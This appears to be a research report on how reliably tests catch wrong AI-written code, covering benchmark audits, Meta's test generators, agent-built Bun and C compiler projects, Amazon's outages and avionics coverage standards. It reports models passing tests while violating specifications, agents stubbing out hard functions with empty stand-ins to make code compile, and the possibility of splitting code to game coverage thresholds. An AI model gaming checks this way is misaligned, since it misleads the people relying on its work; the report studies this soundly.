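Here *w* is the share of changes that are wrong before the gate, *c* is the catch rate, and *p* is the share of correct changes that pass.

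Without a gate, 20% of the deployed changes would be wrong, and a gate that catches 14% of the wrong changes hardly helps. Raising the catch rate from 14% to 25% lowers the share of deployed changes that are wrong by only two points, because three-quarters of the wrong changes still get through. To bring that share down to 1%, the gate would have to catch about 96% of them.

The false rejection rate is 5% in every row, but in the first row most rejected changes are correct (last column). A team with such a gate would learn that rejections are usually mistakes and might start to override them.

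### Correct code that fails the tests

SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the pull requests in which people fixed its 500 issues, and it hides these tests from the agent. Some of them fail before the fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and check that a change hasn't broken the rest of the program.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests, the problem description or both. Of all 138 problems, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

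One problem is to make a diagram tool read type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function a different name fails before any test checks its behaviour. Another problem comes from a pull request that fixed three faults in one mathematical function. The problem description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three.

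OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362. Neither percentage is the share of correct changes that the tests reject, because a correct change can still pass a flawed test, for instance if the agent happens to pick the expected name or the name was in its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning referred to a parameter from a later release of the software.

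OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

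Models can pass some broken tasks. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the models passed at least a third of those. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that they accept incomplete work. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while in the agent-assisted review the figure was 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews. An audit that starts from failed attempts, as the one of SWE-bench Verified did, is likely to overlook lenient tests because incomplete changes pass them.

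*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one person audited the full set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a lower figure than OpenAI's. That audit counted only tasks whose tests reject correct code, so the two audits may agree more closely than their totals suggest.

### Wrong code that passes the tests

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked directly for lenient tests. They had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks from the same source. They ran the extra tests on the original human fixes and on agents' changes that had already passed. When an agent's change behaved differently from the human fix, two of the researchers examined the tests and code to decide whether the original tests had been inadequate.

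One task concerned seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The issue asked that a function for fitting a curve to x and y values handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both x and y. One agent's change removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed when only x had a missing value.

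The extra tests revealed 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing changes (15.7%) were wrong in Verified and 170 of 599 (28.4%) in Lite. These rates apply only to tasks with inadequate tests, and the search left out tasks that no agent had passed.

Yu and colleagues found a second source of false acceptances in the script that reads the test results. When a test's name and result appeared on different lines of the log, the script could record a comment as the test's name. Correcting the script exposed 79 wrong changes in SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passes, nearly as many as the new tests exposed. A company's gate has the same kind of script, which few people check.

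After both corrections, the leading agent on SWE-bench Verified lost 7 of its 275 passes (2.5%), which lowered its score from 55.0% to 53.6%. The second-place agent lost 3 of 271 (1.1%). These losses are small, but they include only the incorrect passes this search could find.

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later and more thorough search, found more wrong code. It audited 4,487 code changes that had passed the tests of five benchmarks, written by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and showed that 34.4% violated the task's requirements. Almost two-thirds of the changes came from DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tests engineers wrote from scratch, so the average mostly reflects that benchmark. The table gives results for the three largest benchmarks, with the last column calculated from the paper's counts.

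| Benchmark | Changes | Passed | Passed but refuted | Refuted share of passing changes | Implied catch rate of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 76% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 76% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 73% |

If every failing change was wrong and the audit found every wrong change that passed, the tests on SWE-bench Verified caught 195 of 256 wrong changes. Under the same assumptions, the three catch rates are almost equal, although the share of passing changes that the audit refuted ranges from 7.6% to 43.5%. The agents were wrong much more often on some benchmarks than on others, from 26% of changes on SWE-bench Verified to 74% on DeepSWE. Yao and colleagues take DeepSWE's high refuted share as evidence that careful test design does not remove the problem. They may be right, but the figures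 fit equally well if DeepSWE's tasks are harder and its tests are about as strong as the others.

Both assumptions make the tests look more accurate. Some failing changes were surely correct, as OpenAI's audits suggest, and the search surely missed some faults. Mistaken refutations would make the tests look less accurate, and there may be many because the audit is automated. A cheaper version of the audit refuted 64.0% of DeepSWE's passing changes, and the full version agreed with only about half of those refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. They also cite PatchDiff, an earlier tool that looks for differences in behaviour between agents' changes and the human fix. Its reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing changes they examined as incorrect, and they could not judge most of the others.

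The estimate that tests catch roughly three-quarters of wrong code is therefore uncertain, but it puts the 80% in the opening calculation within the range that good human-written acceptance tests achieve.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that models sometimes pass the tests while violating the specification. This is one reason to protect tests from an agent's edits.

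### Whether maintainers would merge what passes

Project maintainers apply a broader standard than any test suite. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared the two standards twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) made the first comparison, a small one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Of its attempts, 38% passed the tests that maintainers had written for their own solutions. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the model's changes and found none that could be merged as they stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of these had a fault in its main function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time that the issues had taken the maintainers.

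In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know which changes came from a model, though they may have recognised some.

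The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change failed to solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two count as false acceptances here, so the rejections don't show that half of the changes were wrong. According to METR, moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus mostly turned changes that failed the tests into changes that passed but had poor code quality, so the mix of reasons shifts as models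 improve.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt and could not answer the reviewer's objections the way a human contributor would. The maintainers also had no automated checks to consult. But METR helped the agents by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, to 43 for pytest, a testing tool.

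METR also had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid change for only one issue. OpenAI's seemingly contradictory finding that many tests reject correct work measures something different, because OpenAI selected problems that a model kept failing. METR's 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check, not a random draw. Even if the 27 issues were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a valid change existing for as many as 19% of issues. The maintainers could also reject working changes that were badly written, so some correct changes may have failed both the tests and the review.

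### How far the audits carry over to a company's tests

The benchmarks' acceptance tests have an advantage over many companies' gates because a person who had solved the problem wrote them and the agent never saw them. When a company's agent adds a feature, the gate usually consists of older tests, which often don't run the new code, and tests the agent wrote alongside it. A catch rate of three-quarters is probably too optimistic for such a gate. It is more realistic for a company where someone other than the agent writes tests from the specification for each new requirement.

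False rejections are likely to be less common in a company than on the benchmarks. OpenAI says the tests in a pull request were meant to check one particular change, not every possible solution. The benchmarks apply them to solutions that the test writers had not seen. In a company, an agent that writes its own tests uses its own function names in them, and one that fails an existing test can usually read the error message and adapt. The false rejection then causes some delay and a risk that the agent alters a correct program to suit a bad test. Older tests that depend on a program's internal structure will still reject a correct reorganisation of it.

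The difficulty of the work also differs between companies and benchmarks, and from one company to another. If a gate catches 75% of wrong changes and passes 95% of correct ones, 1.4% of accepted changes are wrong when the agent is wrong 5% of the time, and 20.8% are wrong when it is wrong half the time. A team that starts giving the agent harder tasks should therefore expect more faults in production, even if its tests are as good as before.

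METR's results are the least applicable to other projects. The projects in both reviews are mature, with strict rules for style and documentation, and METR notes that many software projects have lower standards. Developers of an internal tool might accept much of what the maintainers rejected for quality, at least until somebody has to modify it. Lower standards don't make incorrect behaviour acceptable in the same way, and how much it matters depends on the program. The audits count all wrong changes equally, whether they fail for most users or on an input that almost never occurs.

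A company can estimate what share of the changes that pass its tests are wrong by having people review a random sample of them. The sample has to be fairly large, because if reviewers find 5 wrong changes in 100, the true share could be from about 2% to 11%. Reviewers also need to record wrong behaviour separately from poor style, because METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had already merged.

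## Company reports on generated tests and test-gated releases

Benchmarks show how often tests let wrong code through, but a company that gates releases on tests can also see what breaks after release. Several companies have published reports on model-written tests or test-gated releases. Most authors work for the company whose tool or product they describe, and the company chooses what to publish. The reports are still useful because they cover much larger programs than the experiments do, and the better ones list their failures.

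### Meta's filters for generated tests

Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe TestGen-LLM, an early tool that adds tests to the ones people had already written for the Android versions of Facebook and Instagram. A language model proposes a test, and the tool keeps it only if it passes three filters:

1. The test builds, meaning that it compiles with the rest of the app.
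2. It passes on all of five runs, which removes most flaky tests.
3. It runs at least one line that the existing tests miss.

Meta tried the tool on 86 test classes (files that group related tests). For 75% of the classes, the models produced at least one test that built. For 57%, at least one test also passed reliably, and for 25%, at least one also added coverage. The paper's abstract describes these as shares of tests, but the detailed results count classes. The models had many attempts at each class. In later use, only 1,321 of 32,531 single attempts, about 4%, produced a test that built, passed reliably and added coverage.

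The second filter discards every test that fails. Alshahwan and colleagues accept that a failing test may have found a bug, but they think a wrong assertion is more likely, and the tool cannot distinguish the two. This filter would discard Suite D's correct test of the discount function and keep Suite C's wrong one. The third filter would then reject Suite C's test, but only because an order of 100 runs no new lines of code. The surviving tests are regression tests, which suit an established app but give no evidence that new code is right.

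None of the three filters checks whether a test contains an assertion. Meta used the tool at "test-a-thons", events where engineers spend a few days on testing, and at two of them reviewers rejected a test that asserted nothing. One of these tests contained a model-generated comment that an assertion was still to come. That test raised coverage because it ran a method that no other test ran, so it would have passed an automatic gate with the same filters.

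Meta reports that developers accepted 73% of the tests its tool generated, but this figure appears to leave out tests that nobody reviewed. Over three events, the tool submitted 339 changes, and developers accepted 196 (58%).

### Tests aimed at a particular kind of bug

Meta's next system, ACH, uses mutants instead of coverage to decide which tests are worth keeping. According to *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025), ACH starts from a written concern, such as a privacy bug the company has had before. A model creates a mutant by rewriting part of the program to introduce a similar bug. If the existing tests still pass, the model judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original and, if so, writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant. ACH runs the test on both versions to confirm this.

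From 10,795 classes of program code, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed. The model judged 4,660 of these mutants to be different from the original, and ACH produced 571 new tests. Almost half of the new tests (277) ran no new line of code, so TestGen-LLM would have discarded them.

Many of the mutants were useless. About a quarter were identical to the original code, and in others the model had only added a comment saying there was a bug. These mutants wasted some of Meta's computing time but did not bother its engineers, who saw a mutant only as an example beside a test that detects it. A test cannot detect a mutant that behaves the same as the original code.

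Engineers on two messaging apps reviewed 191 of the tests in December 2024 and accepted 140, again 73%. WhatsApp's engineers accepted 50 of 91, while Messenger's accepted 90 of 100. Foster and colleagues suspect that this difference comes from the teams' different habits. The engineers thought that only 36% of the tests had anything to do with privacy, the concern ACH was supposed to address. They often accepted the others for covering untested code or an awkward special case.

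An acceptance rate therefore shows that engineers found the tests worth keeping, but not how many bugs the tests will stop. It also can't show whether the original program was correct, because ACH's prompt states that it is.

### Tests that are meant to fail

TestGen-LLM and ACH both discard tests that fail on the current code. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that tries to generate such tests. A "catching" test passes before a code change and fails after it. The failure shows that the change altered the program's behaviour, and someone must then decide whether the author intended that.

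Meta generates these tests in two ways. The simpler method treats the change as a mutant of the old version and generates a test that distinguishes the two. In the other method, a model infers the author's intention from the change's code, title and summary, lists what could go wrong in implementing it, and makes a mutant for each risk. The model then writes tests that detect those mutants, and the system runs the tests on the real change. The table compares both methods with tests that a model wrote for the old version without seeing the change.

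| Method | Tests generated | Tests that failed only after the change | Changes with at least one such test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any passing test for the old version | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| ACH on the old version | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
| Inferred intention and risks | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

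In the ACH row, Becker and colleagues estimate that a regression test like those from the previous system fails on about 1% of the code changes it is run on. Some of those failures will only reflect a change that the developer intended.

Most of the failures that catching tests report are false alarms too. Meta filters these failures with fixed rules and with language models acting as judges. For example, a failure caused by a badly built mock is probably a false alarm, but any change in behaviour is suspicious if the author only meant to tidy the code. The judges cut the number of failures that people had to examine by about 70%.

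In autumn 2025, the researchers took the most promising test failures to 41 engineers and asked each whether the new behaviour was intended. Eight of the failures were real bugs (one passage of the paper says seven), and Meta judged that four of those would have caused serious failures in production. The other 33, or 80%, were false alarms. With so few cases, the true share of real bugs could be from about 10% to 35%. Meta runs the system only on changes it considers risky, so the share may be lower for ordinary changes. The results do not show how many bugs the system missed.

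False alarms did little harm because Meta sent engineers a short message describing the changed behaviour instead of a failing test to debug, and engineers could dismiss the message within minutes. A gate that blocked changes on the same evidence would have stopped four acceptable changes for every faulty one.

The method depends on an engineer who knows what the change is for. If an agent misread the specification when it wrote the change, and the same agent is asked whether the wrong behaviour was intended, it may well say yes. Like other regression tests, catching tests need an old version that behaved correctly, so they can't check a new feature that an agent has written.

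### Google's limits on mutants

Google limits how many surviving mutants developers see in code review. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), its mutation testing tool creates only one mutant per line, and only in projects that have opted in. Petrović and colleagues report that the tool also picks at random from the survivors and shows at most seven for each file in the change. *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry* (2020), a study at Facebook, reports that Google creates no mutants in uninteresting code such as logging statements.

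These limits keep developers from ignoring the tool, but they make the results unsuitable as a pass mark. Suite B, for instance, detects the "below" mutant of the discount function but misses the "at least" mutant in the same line. A tool that makes one mutant per line would report a gap only if it happened to create the "at least" mutant. *Sentinel* (2021) gives this limited set of mutants as the reason Google uses no mutation score. For a team that copies Google's display, an empty list does not prove that its tests are strong.

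### Porting Bun with its existing tests

Tests that predate AI-written code cannot repeat its mistakes. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, installs packages, and bundles code for websites. In May 2026, its creator, Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

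Bun's test suite was unusually suitable for this because its tests are written in TypeScript and check Bun from the outside, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks per run. Sumner merged the Rust version once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. He writes that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

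The port nevertheless introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has since fixed. Sumner explains four of them:

| What went wrong | Cause | What it took to expose the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Live updates failed in some web projects | The new code made a necessary call inside a check that Rust removes from release builds | A release build, since debug builds worked |
| Bun crashed while reading certain text | The old code ignored a leftover byte, while the new code treated it as fatal | Text in the UTF-16 encoding with an odd number of bytes |
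| Bun crashed on some large projects | A temporary value of 64 remained where a much larger one belonged | More than 270,272 long file names |
| "oxfmt" appeared on screen as "oxfmtr" | The new code handled colour markers after inserting the package name, not before | A package name displayed as a link |

These faults appeared only with an unusual input or a particular build. In the second case, text with an even number of bytes runs the same line without trouble, so a coverage report could not have revealed the fault.

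The suite also rejected code that was arguably better. One test fed Bun a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The old version ran out of memory for nested calls at that depth, but the Rust version used less and read the file, so the test failed. Sumner does not explain how the team resolved this. A team in that position may have to edit the test, and a promise not to skip or delete tests would not prevent that.

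The quality of the result can't be credited to the test suite alone, because two other copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. One of them caught code that compiled but would have released the same memory twice. Reviewers also had to deal with agents that began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins when Sumner asked them to make the code compile.

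After the test suite passed, Sumner merged the code but held back the numbered version for further checks. In the following weeks, the team did 11 rounds of AI security review and ran Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and settings files, on 100 billion generated inputs, which led to about 15 further fixes.

The number of regressions may still rise. When Sumner published his account on 8 July, the Rust version was available only as a preview, although Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used it since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. Claude Code is widely used, so it would expose many faults, but mainly in the parts of Bun that it needs.

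A translation is also the easiest case for old tests, because the new program is supposed to do what the old one did.

### A compiler tested against other compilers

A team building a program from scratch normally has no existing tests. A C compiler, which translates C code into a form a computer can run, is an exception because other people have written large test suites for C compilers, and finished compilers are available for comparison.

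Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access, wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the surrounding tools because he expected agents to solve the wrong problem unless the check on their work was "nearly perfect". The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites he used, and it could build the Linux kernel.

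The agents struggled with the kernel because its thousands of files make up a single program. When it failed to start, they could not tell which file their compiler had got wrong, and all of them kept working on the same bug. Carlini used GCC, a long-established compiler, as a reference. It was a good pseudo-oracle because the agents had not written it. A script compiled a random selection of the files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had probably compiled its files correctly. If the kernel failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again to narrow down which ones were causing the problem.

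Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones. Carlini introduced stricter automatic checks to prevent this, but he still lists it as a problem in the finished project. He also reports that the compiler can't build every program, that it relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on some processors, and that the programs it compiles run more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations turned off. Tests that check only whether a compiled program gives the correct output would not reveal this slowness.

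Outsiders soon found more faults. Regehr, a compiler researcher, tested the compiler with YARPGen, a tool that generates random C programs. The compiler needed 11 bug fixes before an overnight run of about 200,000 programs found no case of it producing wrong code. One bug made the compiler shorten a 64-bit calculation to 32 bits and confuse signed with unsigned numbers, which could change the result. After the fixes, another 200,000 programs from a second generator, Csmith, also found nothing. Eleven bugs is a small number for a new compiler, and the Csmith result is encouraging because nobody had fixed the compiler to satisfy that tool. However, test suites with a 99% pass rate had missed all 11 bugs.

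Others noticed that the compiler accepts programs it should reject. Chips and Cheese, a site that tests processors, gave it a program with mismatched types that GCC refuses to compile, and the new compiler produced a working file without reporting a problem. The blog The Shape of Code found that it misses many semantic errors, and pointed to a free collection of tests for the 80 relevant clauses of the C standard. Projects such as SQLite and Linux contain almost no invalid code, so compiling them doesn't test how the compiler handles mistakes.

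Both projects are evidence for using independent tests to guide agents, but their tests were better than most companies could obtain. Bun had a complete earlier version to test against, and C has a published standard and several mature compilers. A company that asks an agent for a new billing system has no such reference, so it will have independent tests only if somebody first writes them from the requirements.

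### Amazon's disputed outages

Sumner and Carlini described projects they had run themselves. When a failure becomes public without a first-hand account, it can be hard to establish even whether AI was involved.

Amazon's website and shopping app had several outages in early March 2026, including one of almost six hours. The *Financial Times*, which had seen two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the outages, linked them to AI coding tools. According to Fortune (2026), the first version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was removed before the meeting. heise online's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon* reports that the company would in future require experienced staff to review AI-assisted code changes before approving them.

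Amazon said in a published correction that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes.

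The two accounts are compatible in many respects. Amazon's statement covers a few outages within about a week, while the deleted reference concerned incidents over several months. "AI-assisted" is also broader than "AI-written". For example, an engineer who enters a bad setting on a chatbot's advice has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. But the accounts contradict each other on the approval rule, and the public evidence does not show which is right.

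Amazon's descriptions of the one AI-related incident differ in emphasis. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* quotes the company as saying that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems had let a user's error spread too far. Both this and the story about the wiki can be true if the user's error was following the tool's advice. Whether the advice counts as a cause is then a matter of judgement, and Amazon has an interest in the answer because it encourages its engineers to use these tools.

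A similar argument had followed a December outage at Amazon's cloud business. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports the company's view that the problem was access control, not AI autonomy, because an employee had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the *Financial Times* that it was at least the second recent disruption in which AI tools played a central role. Both accounts may be right. An agent can do more damage when it has too much access, and restricting that access can be a more effective remedy than better tests.

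The episode is weak evidence for or against test gates. A gate on code changes would not have stopped an engineer from acting on bad advice outside the code, and a dispute over whether AI was involved does not show which tests a faulty change had passed.

### Counting failures caused by AI code

The same ambiguity affects any survey that asks companies how many of their production failures AI-written code has caused. Based on its own account of the March outages, Amazon could answer "none" for them. Some of its employees might give a higher number, especially if the question mentioned AI tools instead of AI-written code. Managers may also not know which parts of a change an agent wrote. A survey sponsor that sells testing or monitoring software has a commercial reason to prefer wording that produces a large number.

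Even an accurate count of failures caused by AI-written code has to be compared with the share of changes that agents write. Suppose that agents write 80% of a company's changes and that 8 of its 10 worst failures began with an agent's change. An agent's change would then be no more likely to cause one of these failures than a person's. If agents wrote only 40% of the changes, the same 8 failures would mean that an agent's change was six times as likely to cause one.

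A company could compare how often AI-written and human-written changes cause failures if it recorded who or what wrote every change, including those that caused no trouble. To learn anything about its test gate, it would also have to check, for each failure, whether a test had run the faulty lines and what result that test expected.

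## Coverage and testing requirements in existing standards and tools

Companies that write aircraft software must convince a regulator that their tests are good enough. Most follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE. It requires an unusually strict form of coverage for the most critical software, but its rule about where tests come from is more relevant to AI-written code.

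### What DO-178C demands

The amount of work depends on what a failure could do to the aircraft. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to the industry, lists five levels, from A (catastrophic failure) to E (no effect on safety). The table adds the coverage each level requires. "Structural coverage" is the DO-178C term for code coverage. Statement coverage is close to line coverage, and decision coverage is close to branch coverage.

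| Level | Effect of a failure | Structural coverage required | Independent check of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision, and modified condition/decision | Yes |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision | Yes |
| C | Major | Statement | No |
| D | Minor | None | Not applicable |
| E | None | None | Not applicable |

*Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (Zaeske, Albini and colleagues, 2024) describes an independent check as one in which someone other than an item's developer verifies it. Coverage analysis verifies the tests, so someone other than their author has to do it. The standard was written with people in mind, and the definition doesn't settle whether a second session of the same model would count as someone else.

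Structural coverage is a small part of what DO-178C requires. Rapita counts 71 objectives for level A. Even level D, which requires no structural coverage, requires tests for the software's high-level requirements.

### Why the tests must come from requirements

Under DO-178C, a team first writes tests from the requirements and checks that every requirement has tests. It then measures how much of the code those tests run. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) explains that testers must not use the code's internal structure when writing these tests. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes from the previous edition, only tests based on requirements count towards structural coverage.

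The reason for this rule predates language models. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) quotes official guidance on DO-178B, the previous edition. According to that guidance, people who write tests from code have a "natural tendency" to treat the code's actual output as the expected result. This is how Suite C ended up with an expected price of 100 for an order of 100. Such tests also cannot find a requirement that the programmer never implemented, according to the guidance, such as the shop's forgotten cap on discounts.

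Coverage then shows which code the requirements-based tests missed. The team has to find out why, and there are three kinds of explanation:

- **A test is missing.** The requirement exists, but nobody tested it thoroughly enough. The team writes another test from the requirement.
- **A requirement is missing or inadequate.** The code does something useful that nobody wrote down properly. The team corrects the requirements and then tests the code against them.
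- **The program doesn't need the code.** The team removes "dead" code, which has no purpose. Some "deactivated" code is there on purpose, for instance for another model of aircraft, and the team must show that it cannot run by accident.

Suppose an agent working on a shop's software adds a loyalty discount that nobody requested. Requirements-based tests are unlikely to run the discount code because no requirement mentions it, so the coverage report shows a gap. Under an ordinary coverage gate, the agent would close the gap by writing a test for the discount. Coverage might then reach 100% without anyone checking whether the shop wanted the discount.

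The rule depends on good requirements. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that requirements can be incomplete or too coarse to test everything the code does. DO-178C therefore also uses low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. If an agent misread the shop's rule while writing the low-level requirements, it could derive both the code and the tests from the same mistake, and every test would still trace to a requirement, so someone has to check the low-level requirements against the original ones.

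### Modified condition/decision coverage

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is for code that combines several yes-or-no facts. A condition is a single true-or-false expression, such as "the order totals at least 50". A decision combines one or more conditions, usually with "and" or "or". A test suite achieves MC/DC if:

1. it uses every entry to and exit from the program;
2. every condition has been both true and false;
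3. every decision has been both true and false;
4. each condition has been shown to change the outcome of its decision on its own.

Suppose the shop offers free delivery if an order is domestic (A) and either totals at least 50 (B) or comes from a member (C). The decision is "A and (B or C)". Four tests are enough. Each is named after its values of A, B and C, with T for true and F for false.

| Test | Domestic (A) | At least 50 (B) | Member (C) | Free delivery |
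|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different outcomes, so A independently affects the outcome. TTF and TFF show the same for B, and TFF and TFT show it for C.

Branch coverage needs only two of these tests, such as TTF and FTF, neither of which involves a member. If the programmer had mistakenly written "not a member", both tests would still pass, but TFF would fail because a non-member with a small order would get free delivery.

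In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. In a 36-condition exercise from Hayhurst and colleagues, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years.

#### How MC/DC can expose a mistake that the tests missed

Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in which every test passes but the code is wrong. The requirement is "A and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer mistypes A as B, so the code computes "B and exactly one of B and C". The requirements-based tests set A, B and C to FFT, TFF, TTF and TTT. The wrong code gives the right result for all four, and the decision takes both values, true and false, so decision coverage is complete.

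MC/DC is not complete, because the rest of the decision has no effect whenever B is false. An engineer who goes back to the requirement to write a missing test should notice the mistake, for example that TFT should give true but the code gives false. This works only if the engineer takes the expected answer from the requirement, not from the code.

#### What MC/DC misses

The free-delivery rule shows that a NASA handbook is too generous in claiming that MC/DC testing offers "the highest level of assurance for software correctness". If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", every member gets free delivery, even abroad. The four tests in the table all still pass, and they achieve full MC/DC on the wrong code. A test with a member's order from abroad would expose the mistake, but MC/DC doesn't require one.

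Whether a set of tests achieves MC/DC can also depend on how the programmer arranges the code. If one line computes "B or C" and the next combines the answer with A, the tests TTF, TFF and FFT achieve MC/DC on both lines. But the only member in these tests lives abroad, so no test shows that membership can earn free delivery. Hayhurst and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that tests can achieve MC/DC on each part of a decision without achieving it on the whole decision. An agent that has to reach an MC/DC threshold could therefore reduce the number of tests it needs by splitting a line of code in two.

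A programmer could also write the delivery rule as "(A and B) or (A and C)". DO-178C counts each appearance of A as a separate condition, but changing one always changes the other. Tests therefore can't meet the strictest reading of MC/DC, called unique-cause, which requires changing one condition while the others stay fixed. DO-178C now also accepts "masking" MC/DC, which lets other conditions change as long as they can't be the reason for the new outcome.

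MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage when a decision has only one condition. Hayhurst and colleagues describe software from five airborne systems in which 16,491 of 20,256 logical expressions (81%) had only one. The shop's discount function also has a single condition, so orders of 50 and 150 achieve full MC/DC without exposing the wrong price at 100. Hayhurst and colleagues warn about this problem using the example of a 5,000 limit. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy MC/DC but don't check whether the limit is in the right place. Testers of aircraft software still have to test values around the limit because it is part of the requirement, regardless of coverage.

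Groce and colleagues call the official reliance on MC/DC "perhaps troubling", since people use coverage for much more than spotting obvious gaps in a test suite. This criticism applies less to DO-178C than to a simple coverage threshold, because DO-178C doesn't accept coverage in place of requirements-based tests.

### Who checks aircraft software and its tools

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, accepts the DO-178C standard as one way to show that software meets the regulations. A company that uses it must satisfy every objective for its software level and give the regulator the supporting evidence on request. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) takes the same approach in Europe. A company may propose an alternative,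 but the regulator must agree that it is equally safe.

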